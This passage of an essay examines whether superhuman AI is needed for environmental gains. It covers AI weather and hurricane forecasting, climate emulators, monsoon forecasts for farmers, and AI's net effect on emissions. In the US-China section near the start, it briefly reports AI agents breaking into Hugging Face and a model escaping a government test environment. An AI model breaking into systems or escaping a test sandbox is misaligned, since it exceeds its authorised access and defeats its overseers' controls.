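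Four days after the *Qiushi* article, and a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed "to do some joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Trump had dismissed calls to slow down two months earlier, so this was a notable change of tone. Neither government has said what the guardrails would be.

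Senior Chinese experts then rejected the American executives' appeals at a forum in Hong Kong, The Free Press Journal reported in December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. But he said regulators should restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such systems overlap with the recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to limit, so he and Gao may agree more about what is dangerous than about who should slow down.

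Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and still innovates. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. If so, rules that apply only after a model has crossed a limit could come too late, and Gao's exception might be such a rule.

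In September the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The speakers saw the most room for cooperation there, though the channel's present status is unclear. Gong wants the governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Both countries already have incidents to report. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of a British government test environment in August.

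## Trials of AI in weather and climate modelling

The environmental argument for superhuman AI depends on narrow AI falling short, because otherwise people could have the same benefits without the danger. Weather forecasting is a good test of this, since forecasters have run narrow AI beside the best conventional models for several years and compared their accuracy. Climate projections are harder to check, and narrow AI has done less well there.

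### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, each with its own temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how these values change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day the forecaster wants. Most clouds are smaller than a box, so scientists add approximate rules for their average effect.

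The model also needs a starting point, and nobody measures the weather in every box. Forecasters therefore combine observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with an earlier short forecast, according to *From observations to forecasts* (2026) by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the world's leading physics-based global model. They call the result an analysis. Scientists do the same for past weather to produce a reanalysis. The best known, ERA5, goes back to 1940, and most leading AI weather models were trained on it, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*.

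A learned model does without the equations. Its developers show it the state of the atmosphere at one moment in the reanalysis, and it predicts the state six hours later. They compare the prediction with the reanalysis, adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error, and repeat this over decades of weather. If *x*ₜ is the state at time *t* and *f* is the model, a simple version of the training looks for the parameters that minimise the average of

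‖*f*(*x*ₜ) − *x*ₜ₊₆ₕ‖²,

the squared difference between the predicted and actual states. To forecast ten days ahead, the model runs forty times, taking each output as its next input. ECMWF's own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), moves forward in six-hour steps like this. Its developers first trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and then on the analyses ECMWF makes for its daily forecasts, according to *MAUSAM* (2025).

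The learned models therefore depend heavily on the physics-based ones, which helped produce their training data and the starting points for their forecasts. Daryl Kleist of NOAA, the American weather agency, says that much of the AI models' gain in skill comes from training on analyses produced this way (quoted by Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*).

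Early learned weather models made strong storms too weak, partly because they were trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 100 km/h to one and leaving the other calm. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 20,000 if it is wrong, or 10,000 on average. A forecast of 50 km/h in both towns always has an error of 5,000. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though neither town can have winds of 50 km/h.

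### Forecasts and projections

A weather forecast predicts how the atmosphere will change from a known starting point, and anyone can check it within days. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) report in *AIFS* that ECMWF runs its AIFS model four times a day. That gives about 1,460 forecasts a year to check, so poor performance will soon be noticed.

A climate projection describes typical weather under assumed conditions, such as a given path of emissions up to 2080. Nobody can check it for decades, and then only if emissions have followed that path. It also has to describe an atmosphere with more carbon dioxide than any in a learned model's training data. A learned model relies only on past patterns, some of which may change. A physics-based model has an advantage because the laws of motion and heat will still hold in 2080, although its approximate rules for clouds may not.

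A model could therefore be the best in the world at forecasting Thursday's rain and useless for projecting rainfall in 2080.

### From GraphCast to daily use

Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) was the first machine-learning weather model to attract wide attention outside meteorology. In its developers' tests, it was more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and number of days ahead. A ten-day forecast took less than a minute on one specialised chip.

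A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is, so weather centres also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting points or their rules. DeepMind's GenCast (2024) produced ensembles using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Each of its forecasts shows one possible outcome in sharp detail, which avoids the averaging that weakens storms. In tests on weather from 2019, GenCast was more accurate than ECMWF's ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures.

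Microsoft trained Aurora (2025) on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks. It reported better results than existing forecasting systems on all three, using far less computing power. Aurora is still narrow AI, but its results suggest that one narrow model can be adapted to many environmental problems. ECMWF ran Aurora and GraphCast experimentally until May 2026, when it upgraded its own AI system and stopped running the outside models.

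The developers ran all of those trials themselves, using past weather. Daily use is a better test because nobody can adjust a model to weather that hasn't happened. ECMWF put AIFS into operation on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based model, and claimed gains of up to 20% on some measures (announcement reprinted in GeoGarage, 2025). According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, this gives up to an extra day of warning.

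ECMWF was again evaluating its own work, but it developed both models, so it had less reason than DeepMind or Microsoft to favour the AI. The physics-based model also improved more in 2025 than in any year for over a decade. Its grid boxes are still only 9 km wide, compared with 31 km for the AI model, and ECMWF calls it indispensable for fine detail and for linking the atmosphere to the ocean and land.

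In May 2026 ECMWF released a second version of AIFS, which added waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). ECMWF's researchers checked its wave heights against buoys and satellites and found errors about 10% lower than those of the physics-based wave model (*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, 2026). In December the centre added experimental AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026), but it is not yet known how useful they will be.

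### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

Hurricanes are a hard test because forecasters have to predict both a storm's track and the strength of its winds. Large air currents steer the storm, while small, fast changes near its centre determine how strong its winds become. A coarse model can therefore predict the track well but get the winds badly wrong.

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in 2025. Each spring the centre publishes the errors of its own forecasters and of the models they consulted, so its report is the most useful evidence available. The table below gives average errors for the Atlantic in 2025, converted to kilometres, from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The last row is a simple baseline that uses only past averages and the storm's recent behaviour. A forecast has skill only if its errors are smaller than the baseline's.

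| Atlantic, 2025 | Track error after 1 / 3 / 5 days (km) | Wind error after 1 / 3 / 5 days (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Official human forecast | 58 / 151 / 312 | 17 / 27 / 38 |
| DeepMind's AI model | 49 / 123 / 321 | 17 / 27 / 41 |
| European physics-based model | 70 / 190 / 323 | 27 / 55 / 65 |
| American global physics-based model | 85 / 238 / 671 | 24 / 48 / 60 |
| American physics-based hurricane model | 84 / 198 / 334 | 20 / 30 / 40 |
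| No-skill baseline | 164 / 544 / 794 | 25 / 57 / 69 |

DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts up to three days ahead and roughly matched the human forecasters on wind. It used a grid as coarse as 28 km, though meteorologists had assumed that good wind forecasts needed a very fine one. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says the developers don't fully understand how the model works so well. Part of the explanation is probably the training data. They trained the model on global weather and on the recorded positions and strengths of nearly 5,000 past storms, so it can predict a storm's peak wind directly instead of reading it from a blurred grid.

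DeepMind also claims that its three-day forecasts are as good as other models' two-day ones. That fits the hurricane centre's figures for the European model, whose average error at two days was 121 km, almost the same as DeepMind's at three. The advantage over human forecasters was only about nine hours and had disappeared by five days. Cangialosi and Martinez, who co-wrote the report, also worked on DeepMind's paper about the model, but the report used the centre's usual rules.

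The results were more mixed in the eastern Pacific. After five days, DeepMind's average track error was 162 km, compared with 207 km for the official forecast. Its average wind error was 31 km/h, worse than the official forecast's 26 km/h and the American hurricane model's 22 km/h. The five-day averages come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, many of them for the same few storms, so one unusual hurricane could change them substantially.

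Early results for 2026 are even better for track forecasts. By 6 September, DeepMind's model was beating the official five-day track forecast by as much as 30% across the Atlantic and Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). On wind, it matched the official forecast, and the best forecasts came from a method that blends several models and corrects their known biases.

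Individual storms have had more attention than these averages. In October 2025, when Melissa was still a Category 1 hurricane, the hurricane centre predicted that it would reach Category 5, the highest category. The centre relied largely on DeepMind's model for this forecast, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Melissa went on to hit Jamaica with winds of around 185 mph. A year later, the AI predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first predicted a track towards Louisiana (KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026)). Journalists are more likely to report the storms a new model gets right, and the hurricane centre warned against judging AI by individual storms, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026).

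People disagree about how much AI forecasts change from one run to the next. Consistency matters to officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast. DeepMind's track for Hurricane Lowell varied far more between runs than the official forecast did, although it was more accurate on average. But Michael Brennan, the hurricane centre's director, said the AI models were more consistent than the physics-based ones during Isaias. Both observations can be true, since the first compares AI with human forecasters and the second compares it with other models.

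Forecasters also dislike relying on models they can't explain. "It makes us a little uncomfortable," the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told KJZZ. They deal with this partly by blending models. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the hurricane centre added DeepMind's model to some of its blends in 2026 but still leaves the final forecast to its specialists.

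According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the first version of AIFS predicted hurricane tracks very well in 2025 but had no skill at predicting wind, because it was trained on coarse reanalysis data with a method that makes predicted storms too weak.

ECMWF's researchers then trained a second, smaller system to predict and correct the errors AIFS makes. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe training it on storms from 2016 to 2024 and testing it on storms from 2025. Uncorrected, AIFS forecast winds that were almost 54 km/h too weak on average. The correction reduced this to about 4 km/h and brought the size of the typical error level with DeepMind's. For storms that strengthened very quickly, the error fell from about 130 km/h to 43 km/h. The correction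 is still a prototype, and it underestimates the peak strength of some of these storms. Even so, a few researchers removed most of a serious fault within a year or so by adding more narrow AI.

### Weather outside the training data

A machine-learning model might do well only on the kinds of weather in its training data. That would be a serious weakness, because scientists expect a warmer climate to make a larger share of cyclones intense.

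In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is possible but too rare to appear in the records. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on reanalysis data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another on the same data with every cyclone of Category 3 or above removed. Both forecast ordinary weather about equally well, but when tested on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately.

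The researchers also removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic, and this version still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there. The model could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. GraphCast seems to have done something similar with the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. It forecast the storm eight days ahead, though the rain was about twice the heaviest in its training data for that region. Some of the same researchers found that GraphCast had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

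The training data for DeepMind's model includes many Category 5 hurricanes, so the model's success with Hurricane Melissa doesn't show that it could forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

Other tests also found weaknesses in AI models. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based model with GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The physics-based model was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind, and the AI models' errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall but did worse when a typhoon made a rare sudden turn, as Khanun did in 2023.

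Defenders of AI forecasting can reply that these studies mostly tested older models that give a single forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer, ensemble-producing models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones. Most of the team work for the insurer AXA or French research institutes, so they had no AI weather model of their own to promote.

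Each ensemble's score depended on how much probability it gave to the place where the storm went. On storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble in 68% of cases. On 41 storms from 2025, the design behind DeepMind's hurricane model won about 90% of the time. The AI models' advantage was also larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, though it would be expected to be smaller there if they were good only at ordinary weather.

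But the AI models still underestimated the strongest winds, and their estimates of forecast uncertainty were inaccurate. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that the weak winds are partly a lasting effect of ERA5, which itself understates cyclone winds. Their study does not contradict the finding of Sun and colleagues, because it tested the models on real storms, few of which were probably far outside the range of past storms.

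One way around the problem is to give the models artificial extremes. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting conditions to produce a storm that struck the American east coast as Sandy had in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Developers could train models on such storms, and planners could use them to design sea walls. Both uses require the model that produces the storms to be accurate. If it misrepresents what the atmosphere can do, models trained on its storms will learn the same errors.

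Larger ensembles help forecasters anticipate events that are unlikely but not unprecedented. If a dangerous outcome has a 1% chance, an ensemble of 50 forecasts has a 61% chance of missing it. DeepMind now runs an ensemble of 1,000 for each cyclone, which will almost certainly include such an outcome and should show it in about ten forecasts.

### Climate projection

Google's NeuralGCM (2024) combines the two approaches by solving the physical equations for large movements of air and using a learned component for clouds and other small processes. It matched leading models on forecasts of up to about two weeks. When its developers supplied the sea temperatures, it also reproduced several decades of past climate. But they said that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates, which a climate model must do to project conditions in a much warmer world.

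Most AI work on projection aims only to imitate a physics-based climate model faster. A full climate model takes so much computing that scientists can run it for only a few emission paths. They can then train an emulator on the results and use it to estimate the rest. The emulator will reproduce any errors in the original model, so it saves time without making the projections more accurate.

Even here a simple method can be hard to beat. Pattern scaling assumes that each place warms in fixed proportion to the world as a whole:

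local warming = *a* × global warming,

where *a* is a number estimated separately for each place. If *a* is 1.5 for some town and the world warms by 2°C, the town warms by 3°C. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) compared a linear method of this kind with ClimaX, a deep-learning model with 100 million parameters, on a widely used test called ClimateBench. The linear method was more accurate on three of the four variables, including temperature and rainfall.

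The temperature result is not very surprising, because local warming follows global warming closely. Rainfall is less regular, so the researchers looked for another explanation. A climate model produces wet and dry decades by chance, as the real climate does, and the test included only a few runs. The deep-learning emulators had partly learned these chance variations as if they were effects of emissions. When the researchers used targets with much less of this noise, the linear method was still better on temperature, but a deep-learning method could beat it on rainfall.

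So the original test was partly unfair to deep learning, and AI may well add something for variables that don't change in proportion to warming. The comparison is also from 2024, and emulators have probably improved since. But the problem here was too little data, and the same noise would have affected a better emulator trained on the same few runs.

### What more intelligence could add

The AI weather models that beat physics-based ones are all narrow. None of them can hold a conversation or write a program, and some can run on a laptop once trained. A company that wants to improve weather forecasts therefore doesn't need to build superhuman AI, or even AGI.

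Defenders of superhuman AI can fairly point out that Google DeepMind, which made the most accurate hurricane model, is also trying to build AGI, and that its weather models use methods researchers developed for language and images. The race to AGI may therefore have helped forecasting indirectly. But a public weather centre built AIFS with similar methods without trying to build AGI, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the race continuing.

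The other reply is that weather is an unusually easy subject for narrow AI. There are decades of consistent data, forecasters agree on how to score a forecast, and the outcome is known within days. Researchers looking for a new battery material or a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air often have much less to work with. This is a fair point, so success in weather forecasting is weak evidence about narrow AI's value for inventing things. It is still a strong argument against building superhuman AI to get better environmental models.

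Whether a much more intelligent system would do better also depends on what limits the models. One limit in weather forecasting is the supply of observations. The hurricane centre's forecasts are more accurate when storms threaten the American coast, and its staff believe this is partly because aircraft then fly into the storms and measure them. An AI cannot recover measurements that nobody took, but it can make better use of existing data. ECMWF, for example, is trying to forecast directly from observations without the usual analysis, and its correction for AIFS does not yet use satellite images or the heat stored in the ocean.

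Chaos is a harder limit. Small errors in the starting conditions grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every day and a half, making the starting conditions ten times more accurate buys

1.5 × log₂ 10 ≈ 5 extra days.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found a similar gain in simulations with a physics-based model. They estimated that forecasts of day-to-day weather could not go much beyond two weeks even with nearly perfect starting conditions, because the smallest errors grow fastest.

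Learned models have reopened the question of whether weather can be forecast more than two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025) used records of later weather to adjust GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts fitted what had happened. With these conditions, GraphCast had some skill more than 30 days ahead. The method can't produce real forecasts because it requires knowing the later weather, but the result might mean that the two-week limit is too pessimistic. It might instead mean that GraphCast is less chaotic than the real atmosphere. When Selz and Craig (2023) made tiny changes to the starting conditions of Pangu-Weather, the errors grew more slowly than in a physics-based model. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines whether such behaviour is a feature or a bug of accurate AI weather models. If it is a bug, superhuman AI would face much the same forecasting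 limit as human forecasters.

For climate models, the more important limits are computing power and knowledge. Halving the width of the boxes in a physics-based model quadruples the number of boxes at each height and roughly doubles the number of time steps, so the model needs about eight times as much computing power. Going from 9 km boxes to 1 km boxes would take about 729 times as much. AI already helps, because learned models need so little computing power to run. NOAA says its global AI model uses only 0.3% of the computing power of the physics-based one for each forecast, not counting training.

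More intelligence could help most by filling gaps in knowledge. Scientists still disagree about how clouds will respond to warming, which is a large part of why the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives a likely range as wide as 2.5 to 4°C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A superhuman AI scientist might find a better theory of clouds, but it would still have to test the theory against observations, some of which can only be made once the climate has warmed further.

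General-purpose AI has begun to help with the ordinary work of climate science. Zhou, Hawkins and Gentine (2024) used the model behind a chatbot to translate part of a climate model from the 1950s programming language Fortran into modern code that works better with machine learning. EarthLink (2025) is an AI agent that plans climate analyses and writes the programs for them. Its developers said that experts rated parts of its work as comparable to a junior researcher's. ECMWF's *From question to forecast* (2026) explores how AI agents could help people find and use the centre's data.

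This work could be important because climate models contain huge amounts of old code that few people know how to maintain. An agent that could safely rewrite such a model, or try hundreds of cloud schemes and keep the best, would save scientists years of work. It would also be much more general than GraphCast. But AI at the level of a junior researcher is far short of superhuman AI, and these examples give little reason to think that progress in climate science depends on superhuman AI.

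Even a perfect climate model could not predict warming in the late twenty-first century on its own. That warming depends heavily on how much carbon dioxide people decide to emit, which climate scientists have to assume before they can run the model.

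## Estimates of AI's effect on emissions and environmental harm

A better forecast prevents damage only if someone receives it, believes it and changes their plans, and the new plan turns out better than the old one would have. Changing plans usually means spending money differently. AI has clearly improved the forecasts, but the environmental argument also depends on the later steps working.

### From a monsoon forecast to a harvest

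In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers to tell them when to expect the monsoon. The date matters because a farmer who sows too early can lose the seed, and one who waits too long loses part of the growing season. In the southern state of Telangana, the average farm covers one hectare and the monsoon brings 80% of the year's rain, according to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*.

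The forecasts came from narrow AI. Researchers working with the ministry tested seven AI weather models on 60 past monsoon seasons, according to Vota's *India Just Proved A Better Way to Build AgriTech Solutions* (2026). They chose Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS and blended them with a century of rainfall records to produce forecasts 30 days ahead. There was good reason to doubt that this would work. Developers usually train such models to reduce global errors over less than a day, mostly on reanalysis rainfall with known faults, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). The University of Chicago, whose researchers worked on the project, reports that the blend still predicted the start of the rains and an unusual dry spell after they had begun.

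The best evidence that farmers use such forecasts comes from an earlier experiment in which Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024, *The value of forecasts*) randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a monsoon forecast, an offer of insurance or neither. Farmers who received the forecast changed how much land they planted, which crops they chose, what they spent on supplies and how much business they did off the farm. An earlier abstract of the study, *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, adds that farmers who got worse news than they expected planted much less land. Overall, the forecast reduced farmers' exposure to risk and made them better off.

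According to Burlig and colleagues, that experiment used a forecast from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, so it didn't test the 2025 AI blend. The experiment shows that farmers act on an accurate early forecast and benefit from it. The AI forecasts should help in the same way if they are as accurate, but this is an inference.

Claims about the size of the benefit are less well supported. The University of Chicago claims that early forecasts "nearly doubled" farmers' annual incomes, but that would be a very large effect for a text message, and the experiment's abstract doesn't include the figure. According to Vota, the economist Michael Kremer, who helps lead the forecasting initiative, estimates that farmers gain more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. This is easier to believe because text messages are so cheap. If a forecast costs five cents per farmer, it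 has to be worth only $5 to each farmer.

India's weather service launched its own AI-assisted monsoon forecast in May 2026. Every Wednesday, it predicts the monsoon up to four weeks ahead for 3,196 local areas, with an error of about four days, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026).

The Indian forecasts help people live with the weather but do not reduce emissions, which is a much harder problem. A farmer who acts on a good forecast benefits whatever the neighbours do, but a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with the rest of the world.

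### What AI could save by 2035

The International Energy Agency's *AI and climate change* estimates that existing uses of AI could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if they became widespread. That is about 4% of the 35,000 million tonnes that burning fuel now produces each year. In buildings with digital controls, AI can adjust heating and cooling to save around 10% of the energy. Better routes and driving can save 5 to 10% of the energy used in transport, and a better fuel mix can make cement production more than 2% more efficient.

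The IEA reached this figure by scaling up case studies of real AI uses to whole industries. According to its *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, it also assumed that many of the obstacles to adoption would disappear. The agency says there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure this, and that the effect could be marginal even in 2035. Some savings could also be lost to rebound effects, in which people respond to greater efficiency by using more. Self-driving cars, for instance, might use less fuel per kilometre but lead people to take fewer trains and buses.

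Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, are much more optimistic. They estimate that by 2035 AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by the equivalent of 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in just three sectors, which together produce nearly half of the world's emissions.

| Sector | What AI would do | Saving in 2035 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Forecast supply and demand and manage the grid, so that solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more | 1,800 |
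| Meat and dairy | Find proteins that make substitutes taste better and, in the most ambitious case, cost no more than meat and milk | 900 to 3,000 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Fill more seats through shared travel, find cheaper batteries and place chargers better | 500 to 600 |

To get these numbers, the researchers rated each low-carbon product on its price, its appeal and how easily people could get it. They estimated how much AI would improve each rating, then used the past adoption of similar technologies to predict how many more people would switch. They relied on experts to judge which of the three ratings mattered most in each sector. The method is reasonable for a rough estimate, but much of the result depends on judgements that outsiders can't easily check, because the data are not public. Most of the team work for Systemiq, a consultancy.

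More than half of the emissions cuts in the highest estimate come from replacing meat and dairy. These cuts require substitutes to win 27 to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14% without AI's help. Even if AI helps design convincing substitutes, people would still have to choose them over the foods they grew up with.

Stern and colleagues left out rebound effects and any use of AI that increases emissions, such as helping oil companies find more oil. They also left out many possible benefits, including savings in other sectors and better climate policy, so the true figure could be higher or lower than theirs.

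Neither study's estimates depend on superhuman AI. The IEA excludes breakthroughs that AI might produce, and Stern and colleagues consider AI in its current form. Most of the tools they describe are narrow, such as programs that forecast electricity demand or predict protein shapes. Because the studies omit the inventions that a defender of superhuman AI might hope for, their totals aren't evidence for building it.

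### What data centres use and emit

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This was 17% more than in 2024, when they used about 415 TWh, and consumption by AI-focused centres grew by 50%. The agency expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its projection a year earlier was almost the same, at 945 TWh, which is slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025).

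The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year. If people replaced every ordinary internet search with a simple AI query, the queries would use less than 1% of the electricity data centres already consume. But making videos, working through long chains of reasoning and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. People are also using AI much more, so total consumption keeps rising.

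Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much of this electricity goes to AI. According to *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), the IEA has put AI's share at around 15%, with great uncertainty. Joshi points out that Google has published the footprint of a single chatbot query, so it could presumably estimate the total too.

To convert electricity into emissions, we need to know how much carbon dioxide power stations release for each kilowatt-hour. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, so

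emissions in million tonnes = electricity in TWh × grams of CO₂ per kWh / 1,000.

The IEA attributed about 180 million tonnes of emissions to data centres when they were using about 415 TWh, or roughly 434 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the 485 TWh used in 2025 would have produced about 210 million tonnes, and 950 TWh in 2030 would produce about 412 million. The agency expects electricity to become cleaner, so its latest projection is lower, around 350 million tonnes in 2035. IEA staff wrote in RiEnergia that emissions could reach 500 million tonnes if AI spreads rapidly.

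Average emissions figures can hide the effect of new demand. Joshi reports that American utilities have cited data centres as a reason to keep coal plants open. Coal power releases roughly 900 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If coal supplied all the growth in data centres' electricity use from 415 to 950 TWh, they would emit about 660 million tonnes in 2030. That is an extreme case, but many American developers plan to burn gas on site because grid connections take too long. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

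Data centres can also use large amounts of water in places where it is scarce, and carbon savings elsewhere do not relieve local water shortages.

### Which assumption decides the result

The IEA's figures make it possible to see what the claim of a net benefit depends on. Let *a* be the share of the possible 1,400 million tonnes that people achieve, *r* the share of those savings lost to rebound effects, and *D* the emissions of data centres. The net saving in 2035, in million tonnes, is

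1,400 × *a* × (1 − *r*) − *D*.

With no rebound effects, the results are:

| Share of possible savings achieved | Gross saving | Net saving if data centres emit 350 | Net saving if they emit 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | −210 | −360 |
| 25% | 350 | 0 | −150 |
| 50% | 700 | 350 | 200 |
| 100% | 1,400 | 1,050 | 900 |

The result depends far more on adoption than on which projection is used for data centres. Raising adoption from 10% to 100% changes the result by 1,260 million tonnes, while switching between the two data-centre projections changes it by only 150 million. If rebound effects cancel 30% of the savings, adoption has to reach 36% instead of 25% before AI breaks even at the lower projection.

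Stern and colleagues estimate that data centres will emit 400 to 1,600 million tonnes in 2035, a much wider range than the IEA's. Achieving half of their lowest estimate of the emissions savings from AI would be enough to offset their highest estimate of data centre emissions.

This calculation overstates AI's emissions because it counts every data centre, including those that store photographs and stream films. It also overstates the benefits of chatbots by including savings that come from other programs. Joshi cites scenarios from the engineering company Schneider Electric in which generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity in 2030 as older kinds of AI. If half of the 350 million tonnes comes from AI and the same ratio holds in 2035, the older kinds would emit about 12 to 25 million tonnes. Achieving less than 2% of the possible savings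 would offset that.

Narrow AI could easily be good for the climate even if most companies never adopt it. The emissions from the rest of AI have to be justified by its own benefits. These may be plentiful, such as help with programming or medicine, but they don't support the environmental argument for building AI.

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of what consumers use. It also estimates that economic growth driven by AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4%, which might cancel the entire saving. People would have more goods and services in return, and the extra energy might be clean. The agency thinks energy policy will affect demand much more than AI's effect on growth will.

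### How good the industry's evidence is

Joshi collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions and checked what evidence each cited. Only 26% cited published academic papers, while 29% cited corporate publications and 36% cited nothing. He classified 97% of the claims as being about "traditional AI", a category in which he includes generative systems built for a narrow purpose. The other four claims came from one Microsoft document and concerned things like helping programmers write code faster. He found no case where a consumer chatbot had led to large, verifiable cuts in emissions.

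Some of the claims look very weak when Joshi traces them to their sources. Google told policymakers that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by a consulting firm, which had based it on "experience with clients". Google also linked its solar-mapping tool to an emissions saving of 6 million tonnes in 2024, but the footnotes show that this was the total saving from the solar panels, many of which people might have installed without the tool. Even the IEA's report, which says AI can avoid up to half of wasted building materials, cites a construction company's website that offers no evidence.

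Joshi has his own cause to promote, since a group of environmental organisations commissioned his work, according to Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026). That page's headline calls the 74% of claims without an academic citation "unproven", but a company can measure its own fuel savings correctly without publishing a paper, and an academic paper may only estimate what a technology could achieve. Technology companies defended their methods when the report came out, according to National Herald's *Report questions Big Tech claims that AI can help fight climate change*.

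Joshi's sample is also small, and four of his eight sources came from Microsoft or one of its directors. He counted claims without weighing them, so a claim about a whole power grid counts the same as one about a single factory. His count can show that the evidence is thin, but not that AI's emissions outweigh its savings. He accepts that some of the examples include real, measured reductions. He also misreports Stern and colleagues as claiming a 36% cut in global emissions, when they claimed that AI could move the three sectors they studied 36% closer to an ambitious path for reducing emissions.

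Joshi's distinction between kinds of AI is more convincing than his verdict on the totals. He quotes David Rolnick, who has worked on AI for the climate since before ChatGPT and says the AI that helps is generally very different from the AI that uses a lot of energy. "We can have the former without the latter," Rolnick wrote. The distinction may become less clear as general-purpose agents do more scientific work, but the savings in Joshi's sources come overwhelmingly from systems that nobody would call a step towards superhuman AI.

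### Emitting now in the hope of a rescue

Judged by carbon alone, Schmidt's bet that AI will solve the climate problem is better than it sounds.

If the race to build superhuman AI added 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for ten years, the total would be 3.5 billion tonnes, a tenth of what the world now emits in a year by burning fuel. This is a generous allowance, since 350 million tonnes is the IEA's projection for all data centres in 2035. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, so the total would warm the planet by less than two thousandths of a degree.

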